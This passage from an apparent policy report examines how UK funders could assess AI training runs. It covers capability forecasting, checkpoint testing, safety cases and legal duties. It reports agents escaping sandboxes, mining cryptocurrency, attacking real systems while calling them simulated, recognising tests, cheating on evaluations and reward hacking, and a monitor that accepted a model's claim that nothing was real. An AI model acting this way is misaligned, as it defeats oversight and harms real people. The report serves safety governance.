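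These incidents are weak evidence about most award recipients. They involved very capable models with software tools, mostly in hacking tests. A model that predicts how molecules behave has no comparable way to attack anyone. But the trouble at OpenAI began with harmless work, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and a start-up that trains agents on a public supercomputer could also set an impossible task by accident. *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto* reports that an experimental agent called ROME, while still in training, connected to an outside server and used its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. The report appeared on a minor website and deserves less weight than the companies' own investigations, but the operator of a public machine would want to rule out such behaviour.

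### Forecasting abilities from smaller runs

A developer can estimate what a large model will be able to do by training several small ones first. It gives them the same design and the same kind of data, increases the compute from one to the next, and measures how badly each predicts text it has not seen. The errors usually lie close to a curve of this form:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

C is the compute in FLOP, L is the average error, and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer chooses A and α to fit the results from small models, then uses them to predict the full-size model's error. To learn anything about safety, the developer must also convert that error into a score on some task, or fit a curve to the scores directly. This step is much less reliable than predicting the error.

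*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that scores on several popular tests rise predictably with the training budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. But this method uses scores from early in a training run to predict later ones, so a funder could not use it to decide on an award before training starts. The average can also hide a large error on a single task, and the same paper found that some abilities level off or decline as models grow.

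Forecasts are worst when the small models cannot do the task at all, because scores of zero show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this problem with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. By the arithmetic used earlier for awards, those amounts are about 70 and 70,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI's chips. The large model scored 25.9 per cent. The standard forecast was about half that, 13 points too low. When the researchers gave the small models hints, the models could answer some of the questions, and the forecast came within three points of the real score.

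Underestimating a model's abilities is the dangerous error, because the funder would get a more capable model than it expected. The method with hints may fix much of this, but the researchers tested it on mathematics and exam questions, and it may not work as well for hacking or designing a pathogen.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts from small models were useful only when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. If that holds more widely, a developer planning to use a million GPU-hours needs a pilot run of about 10,000. Smaller pilots beforehand might bring the total to 15,000, which is less than the 20,000 hours available through UKRI's Rapid Access route. A funder could therefore award the pilot hours first and review the results before awarding the rest.

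For a single run with a new design, there may be no family of similar models from which to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes this point and cites research in which only a minority of such forecasts held up at larger sizes. Later stages of training add more uncertainty because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, they can produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. That paper therefore estimates the best score attainable with a given compute budget instead of the average score. An assessor would find the best score more useful because the danger depends on what the model could do at its most capable.

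Some applicants will start from someone else's published model, which an assessor can test before making the award. AISI found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Testing unfinished models

During a long training run, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. They can pause training, test the latest checkpoint for dangerous abilities and behaviour, compare the results with those from earlier checkpoints, and decide whether to continue based on measurements rather than a forecast. OpenAI found the rise in cheating only by looking back, but the records it used already existed during training, so a funder that had required regular reports might have seen the trend in time.

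Abilities can change a lot between checkpoints. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed, in three of ten attempts, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview only a month earlier. Progress between models is also fast. Narayan said in his September statement that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend.

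A test that uses little compute may also underestimate a model. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's compute during a test changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast the field appeared to advance. Agents also cheated in all of AISI's hacking evaluations. When an agent finds the answer online, the tester learns little about its hacking ability but does learn something about whether it follows rules.

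An even harder problem is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In April, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed AISI's July incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

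In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent. The lower rate may not show progress, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

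Bad results at a checkpoint are more informative than good ones, because good behaviour may mean that the model is safe or only that it noticed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A funder can therefore use a bad result to stop a project but should hesitate to treat a good result as clearance to continue.

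Testing carries risks of its own. All the attacks in July happened during tests, and one of Anthropic's cases involved a checkpoint that the company never released. If a funder requires a start-up to test its model for hacking, the test could cause the kind of incident that the funder wants to prevent. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected". Few small companies could build such an environment alone, so the funder might have to provide one.

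### Capability thresholds

A developer can decide before training what to do if a model becomes dangerous, without predicting how capable it will become. The developer describes a worrying ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help, and chooses tests that would reveal it. It then sets a score somewhat below the danger level, to leave a margin for error, and lists the safeguards that must be working before any model passes that score. If the safeguards are not ready by then, the developer stops training.

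OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, during all training and testing in which the model uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they must pause the work. In late August, OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned run of trial-and-error training while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

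A funder and a developer can agree before an award on a threshold for triggering safeguards, because neither has to know whether the model will reach it. But this approach depends on accurate tests. If a model scores below the threshold because the tester allowed it too little compute, it will not trigger any safeguards.

A model's capability also does not determine its behaviour. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A rule based on size would have treated the two models alike. Newer models do not reliably behave better either. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

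OpenAI has therefore also promised thresholds for misbehaviour during trial-and-error training. Depending on how severe the behaviour is, the company will contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one. These rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

The safeguards behind a threshold can fail too. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on records of its incidents and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor for that case accepted the model's written argument that nothing around it was real. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A developer that promises "monitoring" above a threshold should say which monitors it will use and what they missed in trials.

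### Safety cases

A safety case combines all this evidence in one argument that a system is safe in the setting where its developer trains or uses it. AISI defines the term broadly enough to cover a training run as well as a product. The developer starts with a claim, for example that training this model will not cause serious harm to outsiders. It then divides the claim into smaller claims that together would prove it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer looks for missing steps and for facts that would make a step false.

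The simplest safety case argues that the system could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. For a chemistry model that cannot run programs or reach a network, the part about attacks during training might take half a page. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will work, which takes far more evidence.

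It is hard to find studies that compare safety cases for AI with what happened later, so nobody can put a figure on their accuracy. The summer's incidents offer a rough substitute, because each organisation relied on an assumption that a safety case would have had to state:

- OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet through the shared software store.
- Anthropic assumed that its partner's tests had no internet connection.
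- AISI assumed that agents with internet access would not use it against real people.

All three assumptions were wrong. A reviewer could have shown that Anthropic's was wrong by trying the connection. AISI says it had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as abilities advanced, so a reviewer might have helped by asking when the decision was last checked. OpenAI's assumption was the hardest to catch because the flaws in the software store were unknown. A reviewer could still have asked what would happen if the agents got through, and learned that the monitors OpenAI used on many of its training runs did not cover these tests.

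Assessors can also test a sandbox before there is a model to put in it. In March AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox, and in July its engineers used leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. A funder could have an existing agent attack a start-up's sandbox in the same way. It would have to repeat the test as models improve, because newer agents may break out of a sandbox that earlier ones could not.

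A safety case written for an application for funding or computing time will therefore go out of date during a long training run. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely less on a single review before deployment and more on monitoring and "recurrent authorization", renewing permission as new evidence comes in. The same reasoning applies to training.

### Systems that learn mainly by trial and error

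The forecasting research above is about language models. Ineffable Intelligence plans to train agents in simulations instead, and it is hard to find measurements of how well anyone can predict dangerous abilities in such systems. The closest evidence comes from the trial-and-error training that language models get after learning from text.

One lesson from that stage, that developers often reward something other than what they intended, probably applies to all such systems. In a well-known early example, which OpenAI recalls in its account of the July attack, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. In 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. The developers had made the same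 kind of mistake in the reward, but the second agent was able to break into a computer system to exploit it.

The boat race also shows why forecasts are less useful here. A developer could plot the agent's score against compute in a few small runs and extrapolate a smooth curve. Even if the curve were accurate, the developer could not tell from a rising score whether the agent was racing or going round in circles, and would have to watch what it did.

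Monitoring may also be harder for an agent that learned from scratch in a simulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all relied heavily on the reasoning that their models write in ordinary language before they act. Such an agent might produce nothing a person could read, so the monitors now used for language models could not simply be transferred to it. Investigators would have to work from its actions, and perhaps from the numbers inside the model, which are much harder to interpret.

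One advantage of simulation is that agents with no outside connection can harm only simulated people while they learn. Before funding or computing time is awarded, an assessor can check whether the agents have such a connection, what actions they can take and what earns them a reward. The danger comes later, when the developer connects an agent to real systems. Mythos 5 attacked real computers while describing them as simulated, although it had learned a great deal about the real world from text. An agent that had encountered only simulations might be even worse at telling the difference, though nobody has yet tested this on a system like the one Silver wants to build.

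### What an assessor can know at each stage

Before an award, an assessor can learn a lot about the developer but little about the model. That is enough to exempt a company whose system has no means of doing serious harm, and to refuse one that cannot explain how it would confine an agent or stop a training run. For a language model of a familiar design, pilot runs can also give a rough estimate of general ability. It would seldom be fair to refuse an award only because of what a model might turn out to do, unless the applicant starts from a model that is already dangerous.

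Most of what matters about the model itself becomes measurable at checkpoints during training, if the award requires the developer to test them and report the results. Some facts emerge only at the end of training or later, because they depend on months of use or on what other people do with the model. The balance between what can be measured at checkpoints and what emerges later differs greatly among the three companies whose awards are compared above.

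| | Before the award | At a checkpoint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine's coding model | Abilities of any model it starts from; forecasts from pilot runs; strength of the sandbox | Hacking ability; how often it cheats | What customers do with it on machines that nobody else can see |
| Potential Sciences' chemistry model | Training data; whether it can run programs or reach a network | How well it predicts which molecules are poisonous | What someone could make it do with further training, if the weights got out |
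| Ineffable's agents | Rewards; possible actions; connections outside the simulation | New abilities; how the agents treat one another | How they behave outside the simulation |

An assessor could finish most of the work on Potential Sciences before the award. An assessor would learn the least from Ineffable's application, and the right-hand column may never apply to it, because Silver wants a system that keeps learning without limit. Ineffable's funders would have to keep assessing the system for as long as it kept learning.

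## Whether existing law already requires an assessment

No UK statute requires a public body to assess the safety of an AI model before paying for its training. In published evidence, a witness told a parliamentary committee that "very few rules" apply to developing, fine-tuning or hosting AI, except in fields such as medicine. A legal duty to assess safety would therefore have to come from general rules about how public bodies make decisions and spend money. Claimants enforce most of those rules through judicial review, where a judge decides only whether the public body acted lawfully.

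Nobody appears to have challenged a Sovereign AI or AIRR award in court. There is no public record of a claim, a pre-action letter (the formal warning a claimant sends first) or a crowdfunding campaign for a claim. Tomlinson and Thomas argue in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government* that the law is unpredictable because there have been so few judgments on AI in government, and they are writing about public bodies that use AI, not ones that pay for its development. Whether existing law requires an assessment is therefore untested, and the best guide is how judges have treated other kinds of risky public spending.

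In November, four American campaign groups sued developers instead of funders, asking a court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They rely on the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and later incidents. Campaign groups in England have few comparable ways to sue a private company, so a group that objected to publicly funded training would be more likely to sue the public body.

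### An imaginary award

Suppose that in early 2027 the government gives a start-up called Alder a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train agents that find and repair weaknesses in software. Alder could not afford the computing time itself. Sovereign AI also buys £5 million of Alder's shares alongside private investors. Officials score the application on the four published criteria and check the company's accounts and ownership, but nobody asks what the agents could do if they got onto the internet, or who would stop the training run. A campaign group finds out and challenges the government's support for Alder in court.

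### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

The group's most natural argument rests on a minister's duty to ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a case about selection by ability in schools. In 1976 the Labour education secretary ordered Tameside council, which the Conservatives had just won, to carry out the previous council's plan to end selection. The House of Lords held that his order was unlawful. The law firm CMS calls the duty the Tameside principle in *Court challenge to LNG project funding*.

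The duty to inquire before making a decision is limited. In *Friends of the Earth Ltd v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2022), the High Court adopted a test from an earlier case about where to rebury Richard III. The test is whether a rational person exercising the power in question could have made the decision without considering the missing fact or taking reasonable steps to discover it. A judge can intervene only if the fact was so central that deciding without it was irrational, not merely because more research would have been sensible. IEMA's *Appeal against approved investment in a liquefied natural gas project in Mozambique* likewise explains that the decision-maker chooses how to inquire and how thoroughly, unless the choice is irrational.

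Two points from the case law would help the group suing over Alder. Judges have said that the wider a minister's discretion, the more important it is that the minister has the relevant material before exercising it, and the discretion to pick AI companies is very wide. The High Court also accepted that a decision-maker may in practice have to consult outside bodies with special knowledge. AISI is such a body, and it has published an account of its own incident with hacking agents. An official who gives a million GPU-hours to a company training hacking agents without asking AISI or the company how the agents will be confined has ignored a danger that the government itself has described publicly.

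The department would answer that it judged the application on growth, technical quality and national capability, that the harm was speculative, and that AISI tests models before release. That might well be enough. But its position would be much stronger if an official had written one page saying that Alder's agents would train without an internet connection and that the remaining risk was acceptable. The group could then no longer say that nobody had inquired. It would have to argue that the inquiry was too thin for any rational person to accept, an argument claimants seldom win.

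### What a minister must take into account

A related line of attack concerns the considerations that went into the decision. The leading case is about a third runway at Heathrow. In 2018 the transport secretary adopted a policy statement in favour of the runway, and Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that he should have taken account of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2020. In December the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and set out three kinds of consideration:

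- those that a statute requires the decision-maker to weigh, expressly or by implication
- those that a statute forbids
- everything else of relevance, which the decision-maker may weigh or not as he or she thinks right

Safety is an optional consideration for AI awards, because no statute requires or forbids the funder to weigh it. A decision-maker who leaves out an optional consideration acts unlawfully only if it was so obviously material that no rational person would have ignored it. The court distinguished between a minister who never thinks about a matter and one who thinks about it and decides to give it no weight. Both decisions can be lawful, but the second is easier to defend because the minister can explain the reasoning.

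Whether safety is "obviously material" would depend on the company. It plainly isn't for a firm that designs chips and doesn't train models. The case is quite strong for Alder, and stronger in 2027 than when the fund launched in April 2026, because a judge looks at what officials knew or should have known when they made the decision. Since April, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, the AI minister has made a written statement about the incidents, and the prime minister has read out a warning that AI could outpace human oversight.

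Those statements help the group show what the government knew, but they do not create a rule for the fund to follow. The Heathrow campaigners had relied on what two ministers told Parliament about the Paris temperature goal. The Supreme Court held that these remarks were not "government policy" under the planning statute, which required something more formal. By the same reasoning, Burnham's remark that humans must always keep control of AI would not oblige officials to check whether Alder can keep control of its AI.

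### Public money for Mozambican gas

The closest precedent concerns UK Export Finance (UKEF), a government department that provides loans and guarantees to help overseas customers buy British goods. In 2020 it agreed to support a gas project off Mozambique with up to $1.15 billion, as part of a package of about $14.4 billion. The foreign, business and international development secretaries had opposed the decision on climate grounds. Friends of the Earth argued that UKEF could not rationally conclude that the funding was compatible with the Paris Agreement without first calculating the project's "Scope 3" emissions, which come mostly from customers burning the gas.

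The two High Court judges could not agree, so the claim failed. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith thought UKEF was entitled to a wide margin of judgement because it was the first UK department to attempt such an assessment, there was no recognised method, the work involved predictions, and reasonable experts could differ. He added that officials may study a consideration less rigorously when it is one of many and will not decide the outcome. Mrs Justice Thornton would have ruled the decision unlawful because UKEF had no figures for the emissions and so no rational basis for its view that the project fitted the Paris goals.

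The Court of Appeal (2023) sided with the government on every point. It held that UKEF needed only a "tenable" view of what the Paris Agreement required and had not breached its duty of inquiry. LMA's *Legal & Regulatory News* adds that UKEF had chosen to consider the treaty but had no legal duty to, and that a court would not tell it how much weight to give the treaty. The UK Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth Ltd v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2023) records that three justices refused permission for a further appeal in June 2023 because they found no arguable point of law.

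Nearly everything Stuart-Smith said about climate forecasts in 2020 is also true of forecasts about AI models. There is no settled method for predicting what a model will be able to do, experts disagree, and the fund has few specialists in the subject. If officials had attempted even a rough assessment of Alder, a judge would almost certainly accept it.

But the Mozambique case gives less support to a funder that made no attempt at an assessment. UKEF routinely reviewed environmental, social and human rights risks. It also obtained a climate report, and the dispute went as far as the prime minister. The Alder case would lack two of the facts that the Court of Appeal relied on. UKEF had always understood that the Scope 3 emissions were much larger than the others, even before it had a figure, whereas nobody had considered how much harm Alder's agents might do. And UKEF knew that the gas project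 would go ahead without British money, but Alder cannot train its agents without the state's computing time.

On that last point, Ineffable Intelligence is much more like the gas project. It had raised over a billion dollars elsewhere, so its public investors could argue that a refusal would have changed nothing. A legal challenge is therefore most likely to succeed against the awards that make the most difference. In practice, these are large grants of computing time to companies that have little of their own.

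After the courts had ruled on the gas project, ministers decided in December 2025 to withdraw British support for it, saying that the risks had grown since 2020.

### When a statute requires an assessment

The result can be different when Parliament has made assessment compulsory. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the council had given a developer planning permission to produce oil at Horse Hill. Regulations required an assessment of the project's environmental impact, including its indirect effects, but the council had let the developer leave out the emissions from burning the oil. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that the permission was unlawful because the oil would inevitably be burned.

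Friends of the Earth lost its case against UK Export Finance (UKEF) over a gas project, while Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, won hers against Surrey County Council over oil wells. Both complained that a public body had ignored the emissions from burning fossil fuel. Environmental regulations required Surrey to assess the wells' effects, and the judges decided for themselves what those regulations meant. UKEF had no such duty, so the judges considered only whether it had acted irrationally. An AI funder is in UKEF's position because no equivalent regulations apply to training a model.

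*Finch* suggests that even if Parliament passed a law requiring an assessment, it might not cover every danger. Lord Leggatt, who gave the main judgment, said that an assessment must cover likely effects and must not include speculation. If there is too little evidence to conclude that an effect is likely, the developer need not try to assess it. A mass casualty attack by Alder's agents is not certain, as the burning of the oil was in *Finch*. A statute modelled on the environmental rules would therefore cover the routine harms of an AI model but could miss the catastrophic ones, so a drafter would also have to require assessment of unlikely harms if they were severe enough.

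### The funder's powers and promises

A public body can use a statutory power only for the purposes Parliament intended. Judges have stopped public spending on this ground. In the early 1990s the government promised £234 million in aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Officials had advised that the dam was a bad buy, and the senior official in charge of the aid budget refused to approve the money until the foreign secretary ordered him to in writing. In 1994 the High Court held that the spending was unlawful. The Act governing overseas aid allowed spending to promote a country's development, and the judges took that to mean economically sound development.

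Published statements of the powers that the government uses for Sovereign AI are hard to find. Some of the support probably relies on section 8 of the Industrial Development Act 1982, which lets ministers assist industry when they think this is likely to benefit the economy and is in the national interest. UKRI's powers come from the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, under which its research councils have regard to economic growth, knowledge and quality of life. The campaign group could argue that a minister cannot honestly judge the national interest without asking whether a model endangers the nation. This argument is respectable, but judges give ministers wide discretion over economic policy. The Pergau claimants also had official papers that condemned the project, whereas Alder's challengers would have none because no official had looked into the danger.

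Promises are easier to enforce than broad purposes, because a public body must follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. According to the High Court, UKEF's policy in 2020 was to review environmental, social and human rights risks before funding a project, and it would not normally support one that was unlikely to meet international standards. If UKEF had skipped the review, a claimant would have had a simple case.

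Sovereign AI has promised much less. Narayan told Parliament that companies supported through the fund undergo due diligence, so a claimant could object if Alder had undergone none, but he did not say that due diligence covers the safety of models. UKRI is more exposed because it made ethics one of the criteria for its open call. If its assessors ignored an applicant's answer on ethics, an unsuccessful rival would have grounds for complaint. Officials therefore have a slightly perverse incentive not to publish a safety policy, since publishing one makes a funder easier to sue.

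### Free computing time as a subsidy

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 requires public authorities to assess some awards before making them, though Parliament passed the Act with fair competition in mind. These awards are subsidies, meaning financial assistance from public resources that gives particular businesses an advantage they could not have got on the market, and that could affect competition, trade or investment. Before granting a subsidy, a public authority must consider seven principles and be satisfied that the subsidy is consistent with them.

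The shares in Alder probably fall outside the Act. A public body gives no advantage if it invests on terms that a private investor might reasonably have offered, and Sovereign AI says it matches private investors' terms. The best evidence of this is a private investor's purchase of shares in the same round at the same price.

Alder's million hours of free computing time, however, are worth at least £4 million, at the £4 or more per GPU-hour implied by press reports of Cosine's award. No commercial supplier would give that away. The department might argue that a right of first refusal over Alder's next funding round is a form of payment, but it would have trouble showing that the right is worth £4 million. The Act exempts assistance of up to £315,000 per business over about three years from most of its rules. UKRI's Rapid Access awards of 20,000 GPU-hours, worth about £80,000 at the same price,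 are within that limit.

So officials should already have a document that explains why Alder's award, or the scheme it belongs to, meets the seven principles. One principle is that a subsidy's benefits should outweigh its negative effects, "including in particular" those on competition, trade and investment. The words "in particular" suggest that other negative effects count too, and a claimant could argue that these include harm from a dangerous model. No court seems to have decided whether they do. The better reading is perhaps that officials may weigh such harm under this principle but will rarely have to.

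A campaign group would also struggle to bring the case. Challenges under the Act go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, and only someone whose interests the subsidy may affect, such as a competitor, can start one. A rival start-up is unlikely to complain that Alder was unsafe if it hopes to receive a million free hours of computing time itself. The usual time limit is about a month from the subsidy's publication on a public database. If the department assessed its whole scheme at the outset, a challenger must contest the scheme rather than the individual award. The tribunal can order the recipient to repay an unlawful subsidy, which would worry Alder more than anything in judicial review.

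### Treasury rules

Every department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for that spending: it must be within the department's legal powers, meet the standards of conduct Parliament expects, be good value and be feasible. An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails any of these tests must say so, and can go ahead only if a minister gives a written direction, as happened with the Pergau dam.

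Value for money is judged across the public sector as a whole, not only for the department that pays. If Alder's agents disabled a hospital's computers, the cost to the health service would count against the award. The Treasury's appraisal guidance, the *Green Book*, also tells officials to consider social costs and risks that have no market price. An accounting officer who took these documents seriously would expect at least a short account of what could go wrong before approving a large award for hacking agents.

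Departments also need the Treasury's specific consent for spending that is novel or contentious. UKEF needed this consent for the Mozambican gas project partly because the project was controversial. Public investment in a company that says it is building superintelligence might seem to be both, but the Treasury can approve a whole programme in advance and may have done so here.

The Treasury's rules are not law in the strict sense. The Treasury enforces them itself, and the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee criticise departments that break them. A judge might treat a serious breach as evidence of irrationality but would be unlikely to cancel an award because its appraisal was thin. Still, the rules may be more useful than the courts to someone inside government who wants safety assessments, because an accounting officer can ask for one without waiting for anyone to sue.

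### Equality, the environment and the right to life

The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to end discrimination and promote equal opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using AI facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons for doing so, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about possible bias.

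A funder is less directly involved in the harm than a police force that scans faces in the street. Still, if the government funded a tool for diagnosing skin cancer and never asked whether the training pictures included dark skin, a claimant would have a fair case that it had breached the equality duty. The duty would do little about Alder, whose agents are dangerous to everybody rather than to a particular group.

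The Environment Act 2021 requires ministers to have due regard to a policy statement on environmental principles, including precaution, when they make policy. The duty does not apply when officials approve individual awards, and the Act exempts policy on spending and the allocation of resources within government. The duty is also limited to the environment, so it might be relevant to the electricity that a data centre uses but not to what a model does.

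A duty to assess is more likely to come from the right to life, which the Human Rights Act 1998 makes binding on public authorities. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect people from some dangers, as well as not to kill them. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court said that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision.

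The Istanbul authorities knew of a specific danger in a specific place, explosive gas beside people's homes, and training most AI models is not yet comparable to that. With Alder, a claimant would have to show that officials knew or ought to have known of a real risk to life, and that the state had to read a safety assessment in response. The claimant would also have to be a victim or potential victim of the breach, which excludes a campaign group suing in its own name. Parliament's human rights committee did not build its recent report on AI around the right to life. Open Rights Group lists the report's three main principles as equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy.

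The right to life would matter much more if AISI told the department that a particular model was likely to help someone kill people and the department funded it anyway. The department could not safely avoid the duty by refusing to ask about such risks, because the duty also covers what the authorities ought to have known.

Another statutory duty falls on developers rather than the funder. Health and safety regulations from 1999 require every employer to assess the risks its business creates for people it doesn't employ. Read literally, they would cover a company whose AI agents could interfere with hospital equipment, although nobody seems to have applied them to training an AI model. Since the government expects recipients to obey "all applicable laws", it could ask Alder for that assessment without creating a new requirement.

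### Bringing a claim

The group would have its best chance challenging the allocation of computing time, because a government department that allocates a public supercomputer is plainly open to judicial review. British Technology Investments, the state-owned company that buys the shares, might reply that it was acting as an ordinary investor. In a 1994 appeal from New Zealand about a state-owned electricity company, the Privy Council thought that courts were unlikely to interfere with such a company's commercial decisions unless there was fraud, corruption or bad faith. English judges look at whether a body is performing a public function, and a national fund with a declared public mission arguably is. But arguing this point would take time and money before the court considered safety.

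An applicant for judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the decision. Judges are fairly willing to grant standing to expert campaign groups on serious questions that nobody else is likely to raise, and this allowed the World Development Movement to challenge UK aid for the Pergau dam. But in 2022 the High Court ruled that the Good Law Project, which brings many public interest cases, lacked standing to challenge how ministers had made appointments during the pandemic. A group with a record of work on AI safety would probably have standing.

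The time limit is a bigger obstacle. A claimant must act promptly, and within three months of the decision at the latest. The period normally starts when the public body decides, even if outsiders hear of it weeks later. A judge can extend it for good reason. In that time, the group would have to learn what Alder planned to train and what officials had asked. The government publishes little of this information. Computer Weekly reported that the government would not comment on how much it had invested in Ineffable. A freedom of information request can take 20 working days, and the public body may refuse it on commercial grounds.

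The group would then need a judge's permission to proceed, for which it must show an arguable case. It probably could on the facts imagined here. If the judge gave permission, the department would have to explain fully and honestly how it reached the decision (the duty of candour). Even an unsuccessful claim could therefore reveal whether anyone assessed safety.

The losing side in a court case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. In environmental cases, rules limit this liability, and the UK Supreme Court capped the costs the government could recover from Friends of the Earth at £2,000 for the last stage of the gas case. A claim about hacking agents would probably not count as environmental. The group could ask for a cap under the general rules for public interest cases, but a judge can grant one only after allowing the claim to proceed, so the group would have to risk its money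 before knowing whether its liability would be capped.

### What a successful claimant would get

If the group won, the judge would most likely quash (cancel) the award and leave the department to decide again. The department could then ask Alder for a safety assessment, read it and make the same award. The judge would rule only on how officials made the decision, not on whether Alder should train its agents. Surrey council was likewise free to approve the Horse Hill wells after a proper assessment. After the Pergau ruling stopped ministers from using the aid budget, they paid for the dam from other public money.

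Judges can also delay the effect of a ruling. In January 2025 the Court of Session in Edinburgh found that the government's consents for the Rosebank and Jackdaw oil and gas fields were unlawful in light of *Finch*. It left the consents in place while ministers reconsidered, and allowed the companies to continue preparatory work but not to extract any oil or gas. A judge might likewise let Alder's training run continue on condition that nobody released the model.

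The claimant could win the argument and still get no order. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a judge must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. The department would argue that it would have funded Alder anyway. That is difficult to prove when nobody carried out an assessment, and judges are reluctant to guess what experts would have found. It would be easier if Alder had since passed a thorough test by AISI.

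The training would probably be over before a court heard the case. UKEF approved support for the Mozambican gas project in June 2020, and the High Court heard the challenge 18 months later, in December 2021. Running 256 chips day and night, Alder would use up its million GPU-hours in less than six months. A judge can hear an urgent case much faster and can order a pause in the meantime, but usually asks the claimant in return to promise compensation for the pause if the claim fails. Few campaign groups could cover the losses of a start-up whose training run had stopped halfway.

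Quashing the award does not remove a model that already exists. The defendant is the department, and the judge would not order Alder to delete the model's weights over a question that an official forgot to ask. Whether the department could recover the value of the computing time would depend mainly on its agreement with Alder.

A successful claim would mainly affect later awards. Government lawyers would tell officials to record every time that they had considered safety, and the fund would probably add a question about it to its form. The question could be a searching one, backed by advice from AISI, or just a box to tick, and either might satisfy a judge.

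## What conditions could be attached, and who would enforce them

A safety question on an application form changes little unless the funder can act on the answer. An award agreement can give the funder that power through a condition precedent, which the developer must meet before the award takes effect, or a continuing condition, which it must meet throughout. A developer that breaks a continuing condition may lose the rest of the award or have to repay some of it. By contrast, the government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers are not binding, and ai@cam warned that the government would have little means of enforcing them if a partner acted against British interests.

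Sovereign AI has closed its application round for computing time, so it could publish new terms before the next round opens. Public funders can also change the terms of some existing awards. The University of Bristol may amend the access terms for Isambard-AI when it reasonably sees a need, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the machine. New versions of UKRI's standard grant terms apply immediately to grants it has already made.

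### Computing time

The easiest condition to impose is a risk questionnaire. The funder asks what the developer will train, from which starting model and on what data, which tools its agents can use, who can stop the run, and who will hold the finished weights. On Isambard-AI, a developer can already lose its access for giving a false answer. But the answers have to be specific enough to be proved false. An inspector can check a start-up's statement that no agent can reach the internet, but "We will monitor the agents closely" is too vague to commit the start-up to anything.

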